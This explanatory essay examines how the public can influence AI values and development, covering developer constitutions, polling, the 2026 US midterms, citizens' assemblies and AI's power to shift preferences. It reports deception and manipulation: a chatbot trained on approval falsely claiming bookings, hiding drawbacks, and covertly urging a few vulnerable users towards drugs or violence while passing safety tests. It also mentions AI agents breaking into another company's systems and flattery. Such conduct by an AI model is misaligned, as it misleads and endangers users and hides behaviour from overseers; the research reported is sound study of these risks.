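Anthropic replaced its list of principles in January 2026 with a much longer document that explains the character and values it wants Claude to have. A few employees wrote most of the text after asking outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, and the company didn't hold a public vote.

At OpenAI, any employee can suggest a change to the Model Spec. Dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company says it expects the document to be up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so a member of the public who gets a rule changed may still have to wait for the model to follow it. Training can also teach a model something the rules forbid, or fail to cover a situation that comes up only once millions of people are using it.

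Microsoft released the first draft of a code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the company consulted academics and business partners, held focus groups with members of the public, and then gave everyone six weeks to comment. It asked, among other things, whether "human flourishing" is a clear enough idea to test a model against. It planned to revise the draft by the end of the year and use it in developing models from 2027. The public can therefore comment before any model has learned the rules, but Microsoft decides which comments to accept.

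Each document ranks the people who may give a model instructions.

| Document | Who approves it | Part played by outsiders | Whose correction the model should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic | Experts commented on drafts | Anthropic's official decision-making has the final say on safety |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI staff | Surveys, feedback forms and published criticism | OpenAI's, then that of businesses building on the model, then users' |
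| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft | Consultations, focus groups and a comment period | The code comes first, then the business running the model, then the user |

Users come last in all three documents, although Anthropic's treats this order as only a rough guide. It also gives the company the final say on safety. Users still have a good deal of control over their own conversations. OpenAI divides its rules into hard limits, which neither users nor businesses can override, and defaults, which they can. If a user asks ChatGPT to insult her for fun, it should normally do so, despite a default rule against abuse. She can also change its tone, the length of its answers and the point of view it writes from. This is probably the most reliable influence most people have over any AI model, but it ends with the conversation and doesn't affect anyone else's.

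All three companies want their models to accept being stopped. Microsoft's draft requires its models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* (2026) reports that the draft also rejects legal rights for AI. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to object to instructions, even from Anthropic, and to refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong. But it says Claude shouldn't lie, sabotage its work or try to escape to prevent Anthropic from pausing or retraining it. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

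That last rule would protect the public from one of the dangers described earlier, a leader who uses obedient AI to carry out a coup. But Anthropic can change the rule it wrote, and nobody outside the company could stop it from training a later model without such a rule.

### Is consultation enough?

Anthropic says it makes the final decisions about Claude because current laws and norms make it responsible for the model, not because it has any special wisdom. It also says that a Claude that picked a different overseer for itself would be dangerous. That is a good argument against letting Claude choose its overseer, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't agree to share those decisions with an outside body and then train Claude to respect that arrangement.

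OpenAI argues that the rules for its models, the training process and its effects on the world are together too complicated for any one person to keep in mind, so it relies on review by many specialists. It rejected letting its models decide for themselves what would be good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions for everyone. Instead, it wants models to follow instructions within published limits, which the public can read and criticise. This leaves users more freedom, but OpenAI still has to decide where the limits go. One of its three goals for the Model Spec is to keep its own "license to operate", and the public might draw some of the limits differently if it didn't share that goal.

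Critics answer that consultation without power is only for show. The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein made the classic version of this argument in her 1969 essay on town planning, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. She put consultation in the middle of an eight-rung ladder and classed it as tokenism, because officials who ask for people's opinions remain free to ignore them.

This goes too far if it means that consultation gives people no influence. Anthropic's participants had no power over the company, but their preferences produced a less biased model and, later, a new principle in a commercial one. Consultation can change the result when a developer agrees with the public or doesn't mind much either way, but the public has no way to insist on something that would lose the company money or slow it down.

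Counting the requests a company grants doesn't show how much influence people had. Suppose a survey leads to 20 proposed changes. The company was already planning 12 of them, rejects 6, and makes the other 2 only because people asked. It can truthfully say it adopted 14 of the public's 20 proposals, but the survey influenced only 2. To let outsiders check, a developer could publish its planned changes before looking at the survey results and explain each rejection afterwards. OpenAI released the participants' answers and discussed some of its refusals, which makes part of this check possible.

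The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen citizens that would select the constitutions for AI models the US federal government buys. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to supply a model that followed a constitution the council had picked. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this is technically feasible, because changing the constitution left the model about as capable as before.

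A council of 100 people chosen at random would have a 37 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. If the companies wrote all the constitutions, citizens could choose only among rules that the companies already found acceptable. A developer could also follow the council's choice in the models it sold to federal agencies while training the version that everyone else uses on its own rules.

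## Can voters decide whether and how superintelligence is built?

If voters could stop or delay companies from building a superintelligence, they would have more influence than any rater or survey participant, because every decision about an AI's values assumes that somebody is going to build it. No country has held a referendum on whether to build one, so voters have to act through elections that are mostly about other things.

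### What people say they want

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In late September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent, including most Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans, called it too fast and 8 per cent too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many people who want that control don't know whom to vote for.

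Fewer people object when the question is about superintelligence itself. The communications firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters at the end of September and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. That wording makes it easy to agree because it doesn't mention anything people would lose by waiting.

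CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults in mid-September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most feared AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most also thought that the United States needed to develop AI faster than China and that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down. Slowing down conflicts with developing AI faster than China unless China slows down too, and the poll doesn't show which goal people would give up.

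When pollsters ask people to choose between caution and speed, most people usually choose caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority chose stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. To measure how much mentioning China changes people's answers, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and mention China to only one half. Comparing separate polls is weaker evidence, but it suggests that mentioning China makes people less willing to stop AI without making them want to speed it up.

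People can believe in the medical benefits and still distrust the companies that promise them. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71 per cent thought AI companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, and 78 per cent thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power.

All these polls are American, and Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. Public First, a British polling firm, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes South-East Asians as the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate it, and North Americans and Europeans as more sceptical.

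*Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) points out that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge a particular policy. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a year's delay, a permanent ban or only a better warning label.

### What the midterm elections changed

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI, also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

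Voters had their clearest influence where data centres were on the ballot. The side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local contests that Mills (2026) counts in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Those votes decided whether companies could build in those places, but a company that loses a local vote can build somewhere else. They also weren't votes on superintelligence. When a national survey of 1,000 adults in August asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent noise and other effects on daily life, and 13 per cent a broad distrust of AI (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026).

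AI's effect on the vote for Congress is harder to judge. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their choice and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted by Mills, found AI at the bottom of his list of what drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Both results can be true, because people can call many issues major even though most have one main reason for their vote. Weeks earlier, AI had also come last of 13 issues in a poll for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a Democrat who wrote New York's AI law. That result is more believable because a group that campaigns on AI had no obvious reason to want it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in the same poll wanted the public, not Silicon Valley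 billionaires, to decide AI's future.

The Democrats also had other advantages. The Straits Times' *US midterms* lists the rising cost of living, the war in Iran and the losses a president's party usually suffers at midterm elections. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats even after allowing for party loyalty and ideology. That is consistent with AI winning votes for Democrats, but people may also have turned against data centres because Democratic candidates did.

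Some politicians changed their policies before anyone voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development. He then announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres, although a campaign group found that officials were still issuing some. Abbott was probably trying to save votes, in which case voters influenced him through the threat of defeat. He still lost to an opponent who promised a full moratorium.

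### AI money in the elections

AI companies and their investors were trying to influence the same politicians. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes two rival funding networks. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which is unrelated to the polling firm, wants stricter rules. It spent more than $63 million and was partly funded by Anthropic.

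Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won. Public First supported 17, and 10 won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its support, so these figures don't show that it had more influence. Close races are more informative. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked at the 12 competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. The side with money from the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost nine of them.

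The networks had more effect on who could stand. Bores lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Nobody can tell from one race whether the $8 million decided the result, but other legislators could see what might happen if they wrote a similar law. Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want, though. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

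Voters in some primaries chose between candidates who both had support from people in the AI industry. Their votes still decided the winner, but developers helped decide which views voters heard most about.

### From votes to laws

As of December 2026, Congress had passed no law to limit the development of advanced AI. The new Democratic majorities take their seats in January 2027, but they will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat agrees.

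President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. The libertarian Cato Institute expects this to leave room only for mild rules, which Londono (2026) welcomes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. But even if most voters wanted strict limits and elected a Congress that agreed, they might not get any until a new president takes office in January 2029. On the shorter forecasts, AI could already be able to do most AI research by then.

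Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the main bills. One of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so the bill might apply to AI much weaker than superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

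The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because it has supporters in both parties. It would require outside audits and incident reports, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Lau and colleagues, its Democratic co-author is rewriting it so that states can keep their own stricter laws, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Stronger public demand for rules could then produce a stricter bill that is less likely to pass.

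States can act without Congress, but public support hasn't reliably produced strict laws there either. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the federal Justice Department sued to stop it, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also describes an executive order that set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws. In Utah, a Republican legislator withdrew a bill that would have made companies publish safety plans and report incidents, but he told a panel he would bring it back in the next session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). New York settled the final form of Bores's law in 2026, and it requires similar plans and reports from January 2027. None of these measures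 lets a state's voters decide whether a company may build a superintelligence.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, order them to withdraw a model. Elected politicians passed the AI Act, which grants these powers. But the Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so voters' fears of superintelligence can't explain why the process began. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later, when the public was paying much more attention.

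At the end of September 2026, Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to their systems. Public worry may have made such promises more attractive, but the companies also had other reasons, including the failures of their safeguards that summer. Since nobody voted on the promises, voters can't stop a company from abandoning them.

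### Does American policy follow public opinion?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to national policy from 1981 to 2002. They checked whether the government made each change within four years, then compared the outcomes with the views of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and major interest groups.

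Policy changes were more likely when middle-income people supported them, but this link almost disappeared once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the rich and of interest groups. The estimated effect was 0.03 for middle-income opinion, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.76 for the rich. Ordinary people often got what they wanted, but mainly because richer people wanted it too.

Critics answer that the rich and people on middle incomes rarely disagree, which makes their effects hard to separate. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way on 53 per cent and the middle group on 47 per cent. Omar Bashir concluded from simulations in 2015 that the original method greatly underestimates the influence of people on middle incomes.

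These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary Americans have almost no influence. They cast less doubt on another of Gilens and Page's findings, that policy is hard to change no matter who wants it changed. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. That is a problem for anyone who wants to stop superintelligence, because companies may build it unless the government acts. If the law banned it by default, the ban would be hard to lift for the same reason.

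AI may also be an unusual case because rich and powerful people disagree about it. Some heads of AI companies have asked for a slowdown, while Trump and many investors oppose one. If Congress passes strict limits, it will be hard to know whether lawmakers followed the public or the part of the industry that agreed with the public.

### What one vote is worth

One person's vote changes who wins an election only if the result would otherwise be a tie. For an American presidential election, the chance is

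p = P(her state decides the election) × P(her state is tied, if it does)

Suppose a state has a 1 in 50 chance of deciding the election and, if it does, a 1 in 200,000 chance of a tie. Then p, the chance that one vote there decides the election, is 1 in 10 million. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin calculated this chance just before the 2008 US presidential election and published the results in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012). It was about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most, such as New Mexico and Virginia, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter.

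This is a tiny chance of affecting a very large number of people. If a president's decisions could affect whether AI kills everyone, the average number of lives that one vote saves is

p × d × N × (2q − 1)

Here d is how much the better candidate would lower the chance of catastrophe, N is the number of people alive, about 8.3 billion, and q is the chance that the voter has identified the better candidate. The last factor accounts for the harm she does if she picks the wrong one. The values of d and q below are illustrative, as is the figure for a very safe state.

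| Voter | Chance of deciding the election | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Chance that she picks the better candidate | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely fought state | 1 in 10 million | 1 percentage point | 100% | 8.3 |
| Average | 1 in 60 million | 1 percentage point | 100% | 1.4 |
| Average | 1 in 60 million | 1 percentage point | 60% | 0.28 |
| Very safe state | 1 in a billion | 1 percentage point | 100% | 0.08 |
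| Average | 1 in 60 million | 0.01 percentage points | 60% | 0.003 |

The largest result is about 3,000 times the smallest, and nobody knows d or q well enough to say which row is most accurate. If she can't tell which candidate is better, her vote saves nobody on average, because q is 50 per cent. If another country would build the same system soon afterwards, d is close to zero.

Even the first row doesn't give her much control. It may be a good reason to vote if she cares about other people, but the election will almost certainly turn out the same whether she votes or not. The calculation also counts the 96 per cent of the world's people who are not American, who can't vote in the election but may be affected by the result as much as she is.

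Voters together have far more influence than this suggests, because they decide the election. They also influence politicians without changing the winner, because a candidate who wins narrowly has a reason to pay attention to them. But this power depends on officials obeying the result, and it may weaken if governments stop needing people's labour and taxes.

### Organising, employee protest and petitions

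Someone who persuades others to vote multiplies her chance of affecting the result. If she brings 1,000 extra supporters to the polls in a closely fought state, the chance that they decide a presidential election rises to about 1 in 10,000. Organisers in a small town can have a much higher chance of changing a result, since a few hundred votes can settle whether a data centre goes ahead.

Employees of AI companies are far fewer than voters, but they have leverage because the companies need them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. In 2026 OpenAI's employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future after the campaign against Bores. Brockman had given it $25 million that year and planned to give the same again, but according to NDTV Profit, he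 dropped the second gift amid their protests. That gift would have equaled almost half of what the network spent on the elections, so a few thousand employees may have affected its budget more than millions of voters could.

These cases don't show that employees could stop their companies from building a superintelligence. Altman's staff wanted the company to carry on under him, and the cancelled gift was political. An employee who resigns over safety also gives up her influence inside the company, and somebody less worried may replace her. Employees will also lose leverage as AI systems do more of the research.

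In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to back an international slowdown, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Unlike resignations, a rule for every company wouldn't give the less careful ones an advantage. But the employees couldn't impose such a rule, and by December the president still opposed a slowdown.

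Petitions give the public even less leverage, because decision-makers can ignore them without consequence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, signed another statement, *We Must Act Now*.

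No government has adopted the ban. An earlier open letter, in March 2023, asked companies for a six-month pause, and none of the leading ones paused. Still, a petition can make an idea respectable enough for politicians to take up. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, which has a similar aim, 11 months after the October statement. The statement may have influenced them, but Sanders had other reasons to act, including the attack on Hugging Face, so it is unclear how much the signatures contributed.

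### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery, usually with quotas to match the population. They hear from experts, discuss a question over several days or months, and make recommendations. Landemore and Tang want an assembly to help set the pace of AI development, and they want it to represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies.

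Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries are in two linked races. American companies say they can't slow down because China would win, and each government fears that the other will gain if it stops first. They think the situation is closer to a stag hunt, although many people treat it as a prisoner's dilemma like the earlier one between people and AI systems. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if she doubts the others will stay. The numbers in the table below are illustrative, and each cell gives the company's result and then its rival's.

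| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Company races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the company is sure that its rival will slow down, it should slow down too, since 4 is better than 3. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 2 + q, so it should slow down only if q is above two-thirds. Trust gets harder as the number of rivals grows. If a single defector ruins the agreement and each of four rivals is independently 90 per cent likely to keep it, the chance that all four do is 66 per cent, just below the two-thirds threshold.

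Agreements like this need a way to check what each party is doing and an observer all sides trust. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in could do some of the checking. But the companies would engage them and define the risks they look for, so a rival government has little reason to trust their reports. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that belongs to neither side.

Their argument depends on the numbers in the table. If a government believes that reaching superintelligence first would give it lasting control over everyone else, it might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing that the rival will slow down makes racing more tempting. An assembly might still help by persuading leaders that the prize isn't worth the risk, but that is harder than reassuring them.

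Assemblies also cannot enforce their recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that abortion be legal. The government then held a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. France's assembly on climate policy had less success. President Macron had promised to pass on its 150 members' proposals unfiltered, but he rejected some, and parliament weakened others. Ireland could follow its assembly with a binding national vote, but no such vote exists for the whole world.

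Rivalry between states makes this worse. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the world's population, about 41 would be American and about 170 Chinese. The United States would have little reason to let an assembly with so few Americans restrain its companies, and China's government might not let its citizens speak freely. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) see global membership as an advantage because it could bring in people left out of the debate between governments. Including them would make the assembly fairer, but it would not make either government more likely to obey it.

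Critics also doubt that people chosen at random could judge a technical question. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts work out how to put them into practice. Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, points to existing assemblies on AI in Snohomish, Washington, and in Utah. The pace of AI development is harder to divide this way than local questions may be. The acceptable level of risk is a question of values, but whether a six-month delay would reduce that risk is a question of fact on which experts disagree. Whoever chose the experts to brief the assembly members could therefore strongly influence the result.

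A lottery also gives each person very little chance of taking part. With 1,000 seats for 8.3 billion people, the chance is about 1 in 8 million, close to the chance that one vote in a closely fought state decides a presidential election. Large groups would still have influence, as they would if an AI sampled people for coherent extrapolated volition. Landemore has also suggested using AI companies' own chatbots to ask people for their views. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*. Using chatbots could let many more people take part, but the companies would run the system that asked the questions and summarised the answers.

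Time may be the hardest problem. Organisers of a global citizens' assembly would have to raise money, draw a sample from every continent and translate the evidence before anyone discussed it. Some forecasters expect AI to automate much of AI research in 2027. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. For example, members could decide now what evidence of danger should stop a training run, and leave officials to apply the rule within hours. But the officials and the companies that own the computers would have to accept the limits before the emergency began.

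## What if AI changes what people want?

Anyone who relies on ratings, approvals or votes assumes that people's preferences are their own. An AI that is rewarded for satisfying people, however, can do so by changing what they want. People influence the result if the AI gives them what they already want, but if it makes them want whatever is easy to supply, they may end up fully satisfied and have no influence, because the result would have been the same whatever they had wanted at first.

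### Which self should judge?

Suppose an AI will plan Dana's evenings for three years. If it doesn't change what she wants, she keeps wanting to see her friends, who are often busy, and she rates each year 6 out of 10. It could instead spend the first year getting her to love videos of strangers quarrelling, which never run out. Dana would now rate a year of watching these videos 2 out of 10, but she would rate it 10 once her preferences had changed.

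| Who judges | Leave her wants alone | Steer her towards videos | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana as she is now judges all three years | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Leaves her alone |
| Dana as she is at the end judges all three years | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Steers her |
| Dana judges each year as she lives through it | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 | Steers her |

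If Dana judges each year as she lives through it, the choice depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Over one year, steering scores 2 and the alternative scores 6. Over two years, both score 12, and each further year puts steering another 4 ahead.

Averaging the judges' scores doesn't settle the matter, because somebody has to choose the weights. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* draws on the work of the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves. If Dana's present and final selves count equally, steering scores (6 + 30) / 2 = 18, the same as leaving her alone. Any extra weight on her final self makes the AI favour steering.

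Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in mathematical form. In the usual model of a decision-making AI, each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward. They add the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can also change. The AI then maximises

total = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is the AI's action, and R_θ is how the person would rate the step in state of mind θ. The formula gives no answer until somebody specifies which θ to use at each step. They compare eight ways of doing so.

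| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Each self, for its own moment | Steering pays if the AI plans far enough ahead |
| The final self, for everything | The AI has a free hand to steer |
| The first self, for everything | The AI can lock in early wants, or make the later self miserable |
| The selves the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still steer her |
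| Each self for its own moment, but the AI must not alter how her wants develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The present self, one step at a time | The AI ignores later harm |
| One specially chosen self | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still lead her away from it |
| Every self she could become, each of which must prefer the AI's plan to its doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

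Systems that recommend videos or posts come closest to letting a person's self at each moment judge that moment, because they count clicks as people make them. RLHF is closer to using the final self, since raters judge a response after it has affected them. Coherent extrapolated volition chooses an idealised self as the judge.

Shorter planning doesn't solve the problem, although it would stop the AI from steering Dana over one year. A system that looks only one step ahead will show people clickbait, because they click before they are disappointed. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

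Their strongest argument compares two cases with identical ratings. Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would come to believe them and want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energetic, she is glad it did and wants more nudges. Many people would say that the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No formula based only on the ratings can recommend both, because it has to treat the two cases the same way.

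Carroll and colleagues show each of the eight standards failing in small invented examples, and conclude that a simple solution may not exist. They haven't proved that every possible standard fails. A richer description of Bob and Diana might reveal a difference between them, such as whether the AI told them the truth. But somebody would then have to decide which differences matter, and the ratings don't show which ones do. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people often help friends whose wants are changing without having a theory of how to do it.

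### What models learn from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B, a small model that already had safety training, and used other AI models to play the users and give the feedback. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.

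In one version, only 2 per cent of the users responded well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged their drug use or violence, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed this. Adding more safety training did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

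The researchers simulated these users and designed their feedback to be exploitable, so the results don't show how often this would happen with real people. They do show that training can produce manipulation that nobody intended. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is a mild real case of training on approval going wrong, although flattery mostly exploits a desire people already have rather than creating a new one.

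### Wanting only what you can get

An AI could also change what people want without saying anything to them, by controlling what is available. Philosophers were discussing a similar problem long before modern AI. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes adaptive preferences as those people form in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back their desires to what is possible.

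In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster used the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He argued that such preferences aren't autonomous, because they form without the person's awareness. He contrasted them with deliberate efforts to change one's own desires, such as training oneself to enjoy a simpler life.

The economist Amartya Sen worried about governments measuring welfare by satisfaction. People who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may learn to expect little and be pleased with small mercies, so a government could survey them, find them content and conclude that they need nothing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She proposes instead a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, including many that people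 in the past preferred to deny to women.

Suppose a superintelligence decides where people may live, and a generation later everyone says they like it there. Their real satisfaction is poor evidence that people had any say in the decision. The test is whether they would now live somewhere else if their parents had wanted something different.

AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because an AI rewarded for people's satisfaction gains whenever they lower their expectations. Nobody gained from the fox's change of mind except perhaps the fox, but such an AI would have a reason to narrow people's options and wait for them to expect less.

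But an AI shouldn't ignore every adapted preference. Someone who can no longer run may come to love swimming, and it would be insulting to tell her that she only thinks she does. Breakey notes that few writers reject such preferences altogether. Nussbaum's list would protect people from an AI that made them content with too little, but using it would mean overruling some of what people say they want, and someone would have to decide what goes on it.

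### How well can AI change people's minds?

The best evidence on deliberate persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

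| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had paid time for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Yet none of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

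The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It answered almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, also found sizeable effects on behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues say the AI conversations that change attitudes most aren't always the ones that get people to act.

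Most of the change wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study, found that only 36 to 42 per cent of AI's persuasive effect remained after one month, so most of the fading probably happens within the first few weeks.

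Views about candidates may be harder to move than views about policies. Hause Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) ran an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points.

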